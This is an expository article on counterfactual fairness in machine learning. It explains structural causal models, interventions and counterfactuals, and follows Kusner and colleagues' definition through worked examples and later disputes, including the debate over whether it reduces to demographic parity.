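# Counterfactual fairness: intervening on protected attributes or on the mechanisms they act through

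## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging predictions about people, such as credit scores or forecasts of who will reoffend. A prediction meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not discriminate. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for machine learning, where programs that learn to predict from past data may also learn past discrimination. Applying the standard requires a causal model to work out what would have happened if the attribute had been different.

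In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit tested for employment discrimination by asking whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee's race or sex been different "and everything else had remained the same". Carson was white, and so was the employee who replaced her. The court reasoned that the replacement's race could not settle the case either way, because the relevant comparison is between the employee and the same employee with a different race.

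The difficulty is deciding what "everything else" includes. Say the company promotes anyone with an annual rating of 70 or more, the woman's rating is 64, and managers there rate men eight points higher than women who do equally good work. If her rating stays at 64, being a man would not have helped her. If her rating can change with her sex, it rises to 72 and she gets the promotion. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) gives the court's sentence the narrower reading, in which an applicant's qualifications keep their actual values and only the direct influence of sex on the decision is at issue. He contrasts this with the total effect of sex, which also includes any influence through the qualifications.

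In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about employees fired for being gay or transgender, the US Supreme Court split over a similar choice. The majority opinion describes the causal test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". For a man attracted to men, the majority changed his sex and kept his attraction to men, so they compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. Justice Alito, in dissent, kept the man's attraction to his own sex, so he compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, argue that neither the statute nor the nature of causation determines which comparison to use. A causal model cannot determine this either, but anyone who builds one has to write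 the choice down as equations, which other people can dispute.

### Equations, arrows and background factors

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and unobserved background factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the statistics of the 1920s and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. Work on fairness mostly uses the version that Pearl developed. Kusner and colleagues write it as three sets, (U, V, F). V holds the variables that an analyst can observe, U holds the background variables, which nothing in V causes, and F holds one function for each variable in V:

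Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the parents of Vᵢ, which are its direct causes among the observed variables, and Uᵢ stands for the background variables that affect it. Each equation is a mechanism that describes how one variable responds to its direct causes. Unlike an ordinary algebraic equation, it has a direction, because the right-hand side produces the left. A change in someone's sex may therefore change their rating, but not the reverse.

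The promotion example needs two variables. Let A be sex, with 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and let R be the rating:

A = Uₐ

R = 8A + Uᵣ

The term Uᵣ covers everything about a rating that sex does not account for, such as the quality of the work, the manager's mood and luck. In this example, Uₐ and Uᵣ are independent.

The graph of a model has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps to determine. Here the graph is a single arrow, A → R. In a larger graph, the descendants of a variable are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards. The models in this literature are acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that the strong assumptions in such a graph are the missing arrows. An arrow from sex to rating only allows for an influence, which might be zero, whereas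 leaving the arrow out asserts that sex has no direct effect on the rating.

The model represents a person as one set of values for the background variables. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, call this a unit and describe it as a snapshot of a system, such as a person at one moment. Given these values, the equations determine all the person's other variables in the model.

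### Hard and soft interventions

The simplest intervention replaces one equation with a constant. To set everyone's sex to male in the example, an analyst replaces A = Uₐ with A = 1 and leaves the equation for R unchanged. The usual notation is do(A = 1).

Setting a variable differs from observing it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this with an espresso machine. When the boiler's pressure gauge works, a reading of zero is good evidence that the pressure is low, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure. The difference can also be a matter of degree. In an example from Loftus and colleagues, a treatment equals a common factor plus noise, and an outcome equals the treatment plus the common factor plus separate noise, where the common factor and both noise terms are standard normal. People observed with a treatment level of 2 have an average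 common factor of 1, so their outcomes average 3. If we instead assign everyone a treatment level of 2, the common factor still averages zero, and outcomes average 2.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, which cuts every arrow into the variable. A soft intervention changes the equation, but the variable still depends on its causes. In the promotion example, the hard intervention R = 70 gives every employee the same rating, regardless of their sex or how well they work. The soft intervention R = 4A + Uᵣ halves the advantage that managers give to men and leaves the rest of the rating process unchanged.

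*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) uses soft interventions to measure how much a rejected loan applicant would have to change to be approved. Each intervention adds a fixed amount to the equation for a feature, such as income. Income still depends on its usual causes, and the added amount also changes whatever income affects, such as the applicant's debt ratio.

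Some practical questions concern only changes of this second kind. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, and its manufacturer wants to know how well it would work without that side effect. The relevant change is to how headaches respond to the drug. Setting "headache" to zero would answer a different question, because it would also remove headaches that have other causes.

Both kinds of intervention rely on modularity, the assumption that one can change a variable or mechanism without changing the others. Several critics deny that it holds for race and sex.

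### The three steps of a counterfactual

An intervention by itself gives an answer about a population. To answer the question for one person, such as the woman the company turned down, the calculation must also use what we know about her. Kusner and colleagues set out the standard three-step procedure for doing this.

1. Infer the background factors from the evidence (abduction). She is a woman with a rating of 64, so 64 = 8 × 0 + Uᵣ, and Uᵣ = 64.
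2. Replace the equation (action). A = 1 takes the place of A = Uₐ.
3. Recompute with the background factors from the first step (prediction). R = 8 × 1 + 64 = 72.

The company promotes at 70, so according to this model it would have promoted her had she been a man. Keeping Uᵣ at 64 makes the man in the calculation her counterpart and not just any man, because it means he did the same work and had the same luck.

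Often the evidence does not determine the background factors exactly. Suppose that Uᵣ takes each whole value from 50 to 89 with equal probability, and that the woman's file records only that her rating was below 70. Her Uᵣ could then be any of the twenty values from 50 to 69. Eight of them, 62 to 69, would give a man a rating of 70 or more, so the counterfactual probability of promotion is 40 per cent. If we instead set A = 1 for the whole workforce and know nothing about anyone, 28 of the 40 possible values lead to promotion, so the population-level probability is 70 per cent. The counterfactual probability is lower because we calculate it using the refusal, which is evidence that her background factors were relatively low.

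In this procedure changes travel only forwards along the arrows. A numerical example in *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) has three variables, where X₁ influences X₂ and both influence X₃:

X₂ = 0.5X₁ + U₂

X₃ = 0.7X₁ + 0.4X₂ + U₃

The observed values of X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so U₂ and U₃ are both 0.75. Setting X₂ to 2 moves X₃ from 1.5 to 1.9. X₁ stays at 0.5, even though a value of 2 for X₂ would ordinarily suggest that X₁ was higher. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes such counterfactuals as purely forward-tracking, meaning that the actual and counterfactual worlds share their background conditions and differ only because of a change in the causal laws.

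The procedure always gives an answer, but the answer may be wrong. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that two models can have the same graph and behave identically under every intervention, yet give different counterfactuals. For example, two hypothetical companies toss a fair coin to decide each promotion. The first promotes any employee whose coin lands heads, while the second promotes women on heads and men on tails. If everyone's sex were set to female, or everyone's to male, each company would promote half of its staff. But if a woman was turned down, her coin landed tails. Had she been a man, she would still have been turned down in the first company but promoted in the second. No experiment can tell the two companies apart, because nobody can observe the same employee, with the same toss, as both a woman and a man. Loftus and colleagues accept that counterfactuals need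 such untestable assumptions. They think the assumptions are worth making because statements about fairness to an individual, as opposed to averages over groups, require counterfactuals.

### What setting an attribute leaves in place

In Plečko and Bareinboim's definition, an intervention that sets A replaces A's equation and leaves every other equation in the model unchanged, including those of A's descendants. If a descendant's equation contains a biased response to A, that bias remains in the counterfactual world.

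In the promotion example, the intervention leaves the rating equation, R = 8A + Uᵣ, unchanged. The woman's rating rises to 72 because the managers still favour men and she now counts as one. A female colleague with the same background factors would still get 64 and miss the promotion. The calculation shows how the woman would fare as a man in a company that marks women down. Someone who asks whether the company treated her fairly may well want to know instead how she would fare as a woman if the company stopped doing so.

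The same thing happens when the biased response is further from the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim give a simplified model of graduate admissions at Berkeley in which gender has no direct influence on admission but does influence the choice of department. Men apply to the sciences with probability 0.7 and women with probability 0.5, a difference they attribute to social pressures. The sciences admit 80 per cent of applicants and the arts and humanities 10 per cent, so men have a 59 per cent chance of admission and women 45 per cent. If we set a woman's gender to male, knowing nothing else about her, her chance rises from 45 to 59 per cent because the equation for department now receives "male" instead of "female". The equation itself has not changed and still contains the gap of 0.2 between men and women. To ask how she would have fared without those pressures, we would have to keep her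 gender as it is and rewrite the department equation so that women and men apply to the sciences with the same probability.

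## The definition of counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues' formal definition separates the outcome, Y, from the prediction of it, Ŷ. In lending, Y might be whether a borrower defaults and Ŷ the lender's forecast. X is everything on the person's file apart from the protected attribute A, and U again stands for the background factors. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every file x and every value a of the attribute,

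P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute can take.

The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides. It gives one person's actual attribute and file, from which we infer their background factors. Ŷ(A←a) is the prediction when we set the attribute to the value it already has. Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction when we set it to some other value and recompute its descendants by the three-step procedure. The equation compares probabilities because the file may be consistent with several values of the background factors. Since the equation must hold for every x and a, a predictor cannot make up for treating one kind of person badly by treating another kind well.

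Suppose the company in the promotion example predicts future performance from the rating R alone. The woman with a rating of 64 would have been rated 72 as a man, so her prediction would change and the predictor fails counterfactual fairness. If the company used her background term Uᵣ instead, the input would be 64 either way, and the predictor would pass.

### A comparison within one person

A predictor can be counterfactually fair and still fail a more familiar test, which compares a woman and a man whose files match. If both employees have a rating of 70, Uᵣ is 70 for the woman and 62 for the man, because managers add eight points for men. A predictor that reports Uᵣ scores her eight points higher, so it looks biased against men in the matched comparison. It is counterfactually fair because neither employee's score depends on their sex. Kusner and colleagues point out that people of different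 sexes with the same X generally have different background factors, so the matched comparison is between people who differ in more than sex.

They also reject a test that looks only at average effects. A rule could discriminate against half the population and equally strongly in favour of the other half, and the average effect of the attribute would be zero. The company that promotes women on heads and men on tails is an extreme case, since every employee would have had the opposite result if they had been the other sex.

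This company passes or fails the definition depending on whether its files include the coin toss. If they do, a woman who tossed heads has a promotion probability of 1 as a woman and 0 as a man, so the company fails. If they don't, both probabilities are one half, so it passes. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability 1. The company fails that version whether or not it records the toss.

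Plečko and Bareinboim object that comparing only distributions does not make a standard fully individual. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, answers them in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts that the two versions can differ, but only in "essentially useless scenarios". He is right about most software. If a program computes its prediction from the file alone, the left side of the equation puts all its probability on one number, so the right side can match it only if the counterfactual prediction is certain to be that number.

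### Which inputs a fair predictor can use

Under this definition, Kusner and colleagues state as a lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps of computing a counterfactual.

1. Both sides of the definition use the same evidence, so they give the same distribution for the background factors.
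2. Setting A replaces A's equation and no other.
3. Neither W's equation nor the equations of W's own causes contain A or anything downstream of A, since otherwise W would be a descendant. W therefore has the same distribution whichever value we give A, and so does any function of W.

The background factors themselves count as non-descendants, because nothing observable causes them.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a fair predictor may still use descendants of A if the influence of A cancels out. In the promotion example, the rating is a descendant of sex, but R − 8A equals Uᵣ and does not change when sex does. The cancellation has to be exact. An analyst who puts the managers' bias at seven points would compute R − 7A, which equals Uᵣ + A and still gives men one point too many. A predictor will rarely cancel the influence of A unless it is designed to.

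An accurate predictor can still be counterfactually unfair. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, some employers refuse to hire qualified people from one group, and those people then default on loans more often because they have no job. A lender who could foresee every default would still fail the standard, because group membership helps cause default. The lender should instead base predictions on factors that group membership does not affect.

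Silva concedes that this can harm an applicant, because a business owner whose customers are prejudiced is more likely to fail, and a loan that ignores this may leave the owner in debt. He suggests that lenders could still use an ordinary forecast to screen out extreme cases, and that governments or charities could cover part of the loss when a loan isn't repaid.

### Learning a fair predictor

Kusner and colleagues turn the lemma into a learning procedure called FairLearning. It needs a causal model and training data that record A, X and Y for each person.

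1. For each person, use the model to draw several plausible values of U, given that person's attribute and file.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, each containing one of the drawn values.
3. Fit a predictor of Y, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, that takes as inputs only U and those parts of X that are not descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer U in the same way and report the average prediction.

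The procedure uses the protected attribute in the first and last steps to work out what the file implies about U. In the promotion example, a rating of 70 is evidence of better work from a woman than from a man, so an analyst needs to know the employee's sex to interpret the rating.

How much the procedure can extract from a file depends on how much the analyst is willing to assume. The paper distinguishes three levels.

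- **Level 1** uses only observed variables that are not descendants of A. The analyst needs to know which variables those are and nothing more, but for race or sex there may be few or none.
- **Level 2** adds unobserved background variables, such as a student's knowledge, which influence the observed ones with some randomness. The analyst has to justify them from knowledge of the field.
- **Level 3** makes the model fully deterministic. For example, each observed variable might equal a function of its causes plus an error term. The analyst can then calculate the error term exactly and use it as an input.

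Since experiments cannot settle the stronger assumptions, Kusner and colleagues call such models conjectures and expect analysts to revise them.

Silva describes another way to build a fair predictor, which uses the scores a person would get under every value of the attribute and doesn't require naming a background factor. Suppose two law school applicants both score 160 on the entrance exam. The first has a disability that halves her study time, and she would have scored 170 without it. The second has no disability and would have scored 150 with it. If the school averages each applicant's two scores, the first gets 165 and the second 155. Each average would be the same whether or not the applicant had the disability, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. The first applicant's higher average also reflects the greater difficulty of scoring 160 with half the study time.

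### The red car

Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show why deleting the protected attribute from the data is not enough. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer can observe race and car color but not aggression.

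The linear version of the example has two equations, where X measures the preference for red cars:

X = αA + βU

Y = γU

Suppose A is 0 or 1 for two racial groups, and U is 0 for a calm driver and 1 for an aggressive one. All four combinations are equally common. Let X = A + U, and let aggression add $400 to a driver's yearly claims, so that Y = 400U. A linear regression of Y on X alone gives the prediction 200X. A regression on both X and A gives 400X − 400A.

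| Driver | X | Actual claims | Predicted without race | Predicted with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, calm | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Group 0, aggressive | 1 | $400 | $200 | $400 |
| Group 1, calm | 1 | $0 | $200 | $0 |
| Group 1, aggressive | 2 | $400 | $400 | $400 |

Without using race, the insurer cannot distinguish a calm driver in group 1 from an aggressive driver in group 0, so it charges both $200. A calm driver in group 0 pays nothing but would pay $200 if they were in group 1. The predictor is therefore unfair, even though it never uses race and race has no effect on accidents. When race is included, the regression subtracts the part of the preference for red cars that comes from race. This leaves 400U, which does not change when race does. In the general version, the coefficients are γ/β on X and −αγ/β on A, so the prediction is γU.

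Including race works here because race does not affect the outcome. In a second example from the paper, a city predicts arrests by neighbourhood. Race influences where people live because housing is segregated, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. The outcome is now Y = γU + θX, where X is the neighbourhood. A regression on race and neighbourhood reproduces the whole of Y, including race's effect on arrests through neighbourhood, so its predictions change with race. The city would have to estimate U and predict from that alone.

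### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The data contain each student's race, sex, score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), grade-point average (GPA) from before law school, and average grade in the first year of law school. They trained models on 80 per cent of the students to predict the first-year average, and tested the models on the rest.

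They believed that race and sex influence all three academic measures, which left no observed variable that Level 1 could use. For Level 2 they assumed an unobserved variable K, the student's knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. In their model the GPA follows a normal distribution with mean

b + w₁K + w₂(race) + w₃(sex)

and the LSAT score and first-year average depend on the same three causes, with their own weights. They estimated K for each student and predicted from it alone, a model they call Fair K. For Level 3 they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, and kept the residuals, which measure how far each student is above or below the level the model expects for their race and sex. They call the model that uses these residuals Fair Add.

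The comparison included two ordinary models. The table gives each model's root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of its prediction errors.

| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Fair K's error is about 6 per cent higher than the full model's, and Fair Add's is about 5 per cent higher. Fair Add does better than Fair K because it makes stronger assumptions.

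To test the two ordinary models for fairness, the researchers assumed the Level 2 model was correct. They used it to simulate students, switched the students' race or sex, and compared the predictions before and after. The full model's predictions shifted with race but barely with sex, because sex had little influence on grades and test scores in the fitted model. The unaware model's predictions shifted in a similar way but by less. The experiment measures how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fair, assuming the causal model is correct. The researchers leave testing that assumption to separate validation methods.

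A second application, to 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, shows how much the results can depend on the model. Police arrested 12.1 per cent of the white men they stopped and 19.8 per cent of the Black Hispanic men. Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and a single unobserved factor, labelled "criminality", influence whether officers frisk, search, arrest or use force. They used this model to compute who would have been arrested if everyone had been white. They present the model only as an illustration, without claiming a solid theoretical basis for it.

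### The causes of a protected attribute

The lemma lets a predictor use anything that is not a descendant of A, including A's own causes. If race is the protected attribute, the mother's race is one of its causes. A lender could therefore charge people more because their mothers were Black and still satisfy the definition.

Kusner and colleagues reply that in such a case the fault is in the list of protected attributes. They advise that the list should typically include the causes of anything on it, so that a lender who protects race also protects the mother's race. Some later authors took this as a formal requirement of counterfactual fairness, but Silva says it never was one. The paragraph with this advice came out of a discussion with reviewers, and he accepts that its wording was confusing. In his view, choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement that comes before the definition,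 and a modeller may have good reason to leave some causes out.

This makes the standard only as strong as the list. Nothing in the equation would alert the lender that the mother's race is missing.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. A lender who approves 60 per cent of white applicants must also approve 60 per cent of Black applicants. Anyone with the predictions and the group labels can check this without a causal model. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, checking it would not require a causal model either.

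Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness nearly amounts to demographic parity, which requires that groups receive the same distribution of predictions. They assume that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, setting every woman's sex to male does not change the distribution of predictions among women. Because women and men have the same distribution of background factors, the women with their sex switched are statistically identical to the actual men. Women and men must therefore already receive the same distribution of predictions.

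This argument depends on the independence assumption, and Silva accepts the conclusion when that assumption holds and the predictor uses only such background factors. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a version of the same result for the Berkeley example, where no common cause links gender to the other variables. Any admissions process in that example that violates parity also violates counterfactual fairness. The gap between men's and women's chances in the simplified model of Berkeley violates both.

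The implication fails if a predictor uses something that is associated with the attribute but not caused by it. The mother's race is one example. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) give another from image recognition in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They edited photographs to change a person's secondary sex characteristics but nothing else in the image. Hair length is correlated with those characteristics but not caused by them. A classifier that relies on hair length can give the same answer for both versions of each photograph and still treat men and women differently as groups.

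The other half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument is more contentious. They start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the background factor U, which parity makes independent of the attribute. They then define a new predictor that outputs U. Changing the attribute does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair, and it gives the same predictions as the old one.

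Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. In his counterexample, a test score X is normally distributed within each sex. The predictor outputs how many standard deviations a person is above or below the mean for their own sex. These standardised scores have the same distribution for women and men, so parity holds.

Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's score as a woman and the same person's score as a man. Suppose a woman scores one standard deviation above the women's mean. If ρ is 1, she would also score one standard deviation above the men's mean, and the prediction for her would not change. If ρ is 0.5, her standardised score as a man would follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, so the prediction could easily change. As in the example of the two companies that toss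 coins, no data can reveal ρ.

The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter say they are free to choose it, and they acknowledge earlier work showing that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is specified. Their theorem establishes that some causal model exists under which a given predictor is fair. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the predictor is fair under the model that describes her actual circumstances, and Silva's counterexample is decisive on that question. The claim that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are equivalent has still continued to spread. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) presents it as established and concludes that counterfactual fairness shares the failings of demographic parity.

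Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school experiment with two simple methods that enforce parity. One standardises the predictions within each group, and the other gives each student the prediction that matches their rank within their group. These had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, lower than the 0.936 of their Level 2 model but higher than the 0.908 of their Level 3 model. But the Level 3 predictions differed clearly between groups. The model assumes that the residuals of the LSAT score are independent of race and sex, and they were not. Silva takes this as a sign that the causal model is wrong, not as evidence against the definition.

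Rosenblatt and Witter also found that the 2017 methods rank students of the same race and sex in a very different order from the full model, while their two methods keep the order. They consider a stable order more trustworthy. Silva replies that the two methods preserve the order by construction, and that first-year grades are so hard to predict that different predictors will naturally rank the students differently.

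### Parity among people of equal ability

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) consider a student whose coursework X depends on gender, an unobserved ability V and random disturbances such as a noisy neighbour. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution for every gender at each level of ability, which is demographic parity conditional on V.

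The proof assumes that ability is independent of gender, that one can recover ability exactly from a student's gender and coursework, and that the counterfactual uses a fresh draw of the random disturbances. A woman's counterfactual is then a random man of the same ability, so comparing her with her counterfactual amounts to comparing women and men of that ability.

The third assumption draws a person's luck afresh, whereas the usual procedure keeps it fixed along with everything else in the background. Generali Lince and colleagues defend the fresh draw by arguing that a distracting neighbour should not count as part of who the student is. But this makes the comparison less individual, because the student's counterpart is no longer the man she would have been that year with the same neighbour.

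Their simulated data show how parity over the whole population can fail to make predictions counterfactually fair. Higher ability raises X in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that enforces ordinary parity gives the same prediction to people with the same rank on X within their own groups, so it matches the most able members of one group with the least able members of the other. This method achieved parity, but a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness remained. The new method, which compares people only with others of similar ability, removed practically all of the unfairness but had a larger error.

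On the law school data, the results depended heavily on how the researchers estimated ability, which nobody observes. With the 2017 model of knowledge, ordinary parity cut counterfactual unfairness to about 9 per cent of its original level, and the new method cut it to about 1 per cent. When a neural network estimated ability for the same students with the same grades, the new method left 20 per cent of the unfairness, while ordinary parity increased it more than sixteenfold. Parity can therefore look like a good or a terrible substitute for counterfactual fairness, depending on how ability is estimated.

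### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The newest methods relax some technical assumptions but keep the original intervention, which sets the whole attribute to another value. Generali Lince and colleagues, for example, replace a student's gender and redraw the coursework. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), which covers cases where the analyst is unsure of the causal graph, sets A to a′, recomputes the person's other features and runs the classifier again. It then reports the share of negative predictions that become positive and the share of positive predictions that become negative.

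*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to systems that make a series of decisions about the same person. Its main application is a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse among 207 patients. Each week, software chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a human counsellor, based partly on the patient's reported pain. The software's policy is fair if, in every week, the probability of each choice would have been the same had the patient's ethnicity (or another protected attribute) been different, with past choices and background factors held fixed.

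The method estimates counterfactuals by matching ranks. If a patient's reported pain is at the 70th percentile for their own ethnicity, their estimated pain under another ethnicity is the 70th percentile for that ethnicity. In later weeks, the percentiles also account for the patient's earlier pain and calls. This works if a single background factor drives each measurement and a higher value of that factor always means a higher measurement. The program then bases its choice on the patient's estimated pain under every ethnicity, and these estimates are the same whatever the patient's actual ethnicity.

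With ethnicity as the protected attribute, a policy that used all the data would have chosen differently in 46 per cent of cases after the switch. Leaving ethnicity out reduced this to 17 per cent, and the new method reduced it to 10 per cent. For sex, leaving the attribute out did slightly better than the new method, with 6 per cent against 9. Zhang and colleagues had to calculate these rates from their own estimated counterfactuals, so any error in the estimates also affects the rates. The methods hardly differed in their benefit to patients, since every policy, including one that chose calls at random, had an estimated value between 56.9 and 57.5.

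Formal verification follows the same pattern. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, give logical rules for checking whether a classifier is counterfactually fair. The rules set the protected variable to a new value, delete the arrows leading into it, and keep only the facts about the person that are not effects of it. In their example, a classifier gives a married man with a doctorate, five years' experience and an income of 65,000 a 60 per cent chance of a loan. To check for discrimination by marital status, they change his status to divorced. Income and experience are effects of marital status in their graph, so they drop both and run the classifier on his gender, test score, degree and new marital status. The result is still 60 per cent, so the classifier passes for this applicant. The rules never estimate what he would have earned if divorced,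 whereas Zhang and colleagues' method would have to.

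## What changes when a whole attribute is switched

Counterfactual fairness relies on a variable-level intervention, which sets the protected attribute to a new value and lets that one value reach all its descendants. A hiring example shows how much this can change at once. A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, X₁ is an applicant's years of experience, X₂ is the rating from their last supervisor, and S is the score that a company uses to decide whom to hire:

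X₁ = 6 − 2A + U₁

X₂ = 50 + 5X₁ − 10A + U₂

S = 2X₁ + X₂ − 6A

The background factors U₁ and U₂ are independent of sex and of each other. Women have two years less experience on average. Supervisors add five points for each year of experience and take ten points off for women, and the company then takes off another six. For a woman with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0, the three-step procedure gives these results:

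| | As a woman (A = 1) | As a man (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Rating | 50 + 25 − 10 = 65 | 50 + 35 = 85 |
| Score | 10 + 65 − 6 = 69 | 14 + 85 = 99 |

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives S = 92 − 30A + 7U₁ + U₂. Every woman would score 30 points higher if she were a man, so the score fails counterfactual fairness.

### Effects that deserve different verdicts

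Of the 30 points, six come from the company's own deduction, ten from the supervisors' bias, and 14 from the two extra years of experience. Hardly anyone would defend the first two amounts. Whether the 14 points are fair depends on why women have less experience. The equations leave out the reason, and the coefficient is −2 whatever it is. If employers in the field used to turn women away, the missing years are a result of discrimination. If women more often came to the field from another career, many people would think it fair to count only the years worked. If women took time off to raise children, people disagree about whether an employer should make up the difference.

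Counterfactual fairness requires the company to remove all 30 points. One score that does so is 92 + 7U₁ + U₂, which gives the woman 99. A man with five years of experience has U₁ = −1, and if his U₂ is also 0, he gets 85. She scores 14 points more than he does, although both have worked for five years and an unbiased supervisor would rate both at 75. This is a reasonable correction if the experience gap came from exclusion, but otherwise the man has grounds for complaint.

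People also disagree about the Berkeley admissions data, where gender affects admission through choice of department. *Causal Machine Learning* treats this effect as fair. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a thesis, presents the same interpretation but questions it, because some departments may have a reputation for hostility towards women, or too few female role models. A test that switches gender everywhere gives a single result for all the causal paths, so it cannot assess this one separately.

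Removing every effect of an attribute can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In an example from *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), teachers use a model to predict which students will fail an exam, so they can offer them tutoring. One girl's parents and earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the model treats her as though she had been male all along, her predicted risk of failing goes down, and she may lose the tutoring that would make up for the missing support.

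### A counterpart too different to compare

The same thesis gives the example of a pregnant woman whose job application a company has rejected. Switching her sex could mean imagining someone who was born male, someone the company merely perceives as male during hiring, or a pregnant man. A person born male might have had a different education and career, and would not be pregnant. According to the thesis, comparing such different people defeats the purpose of counterfactual fairness, which was to compare a person with themselves.

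A structural causal model still gives an answer, because whoever builds it has to write an equation for pregnancy. If that equation gives zero for every man, the pregnant applicant's male counterpart is not pregnant. A company that rejects only pregnant applicants would hire him, and so would one that rejects all women. The switch shows that both companies' decisions depend on her sex, but it doesn't tell their policies apart.

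*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. This choice includes when the switch happens. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) consider a woman applying to law school. If we ask how the school would treat her had she been male when she applied, it makes little sense to change her grades or test score, because she earned them earlier. Both may change if we ask how it would treat her had she been born male. In the hiring example, a switch at the time of application would leave the woman's five years of experience and rating of 65 unchanged.

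### Unmeasured common causes

Even when everyone agrees on what the switch means, the equations may be wrong. Suppose that having a mentor increases both experience and ratings, but nobody recorded who had one. As a result, U₂ equals 2U₁ plus noise. An analyst who assumes that U₁ and U₂ are independent, and regresses ratings on experience and sex, will get

X₂ = 38 + 7X₁ − 6A + noise

instead of the true equation. For the woman in the example, this model still predicts a rating of 85 as a man, because two errors cancel. It attributes 14 of the 20 extra rating points to experience and six to bias, when the correct amounts are ten and ten. The full switch is therefore right in total, but the analyst would underestimate the supervisors' bias. The errors cancel here because the equations are linear and sex is independent of the mentoring.

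Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure the damage when such errors do not cancel. Unmeasured confounding is a hidden common cause of two variables in the model. Kilbertus and colleagues tested for it in the law school data in three steps.

1. Fit a model in which race affects grades and test scores, grades affect test scores, and the remaining influences on each are independent. Build a counterfactually fair predictor from those remaining influences.
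2. Fit a second model with the same arrows, but let the remaining influences have a correlation p.
3. Treat the second model as the truth, use it to compute each student's counterfactual grades and scores, and run the predictor on both the actual and the counterfactual values. The average squared difference between the two predictions is the unfairness.

p cannot be estimated from the data, so Kilbertus and colleagues tried a range of values. As p increased from zero, unfairness rose quickly at first, changed only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect a small misfit in the model caused the first rise and numerical instability the last. They then used answers from a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. This time they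 used an algorithm to search for the correlations, within a set limit, that produced the most unfairness, and the pattern was similar. In both datasets, the predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one using all the data and one leaving out race.

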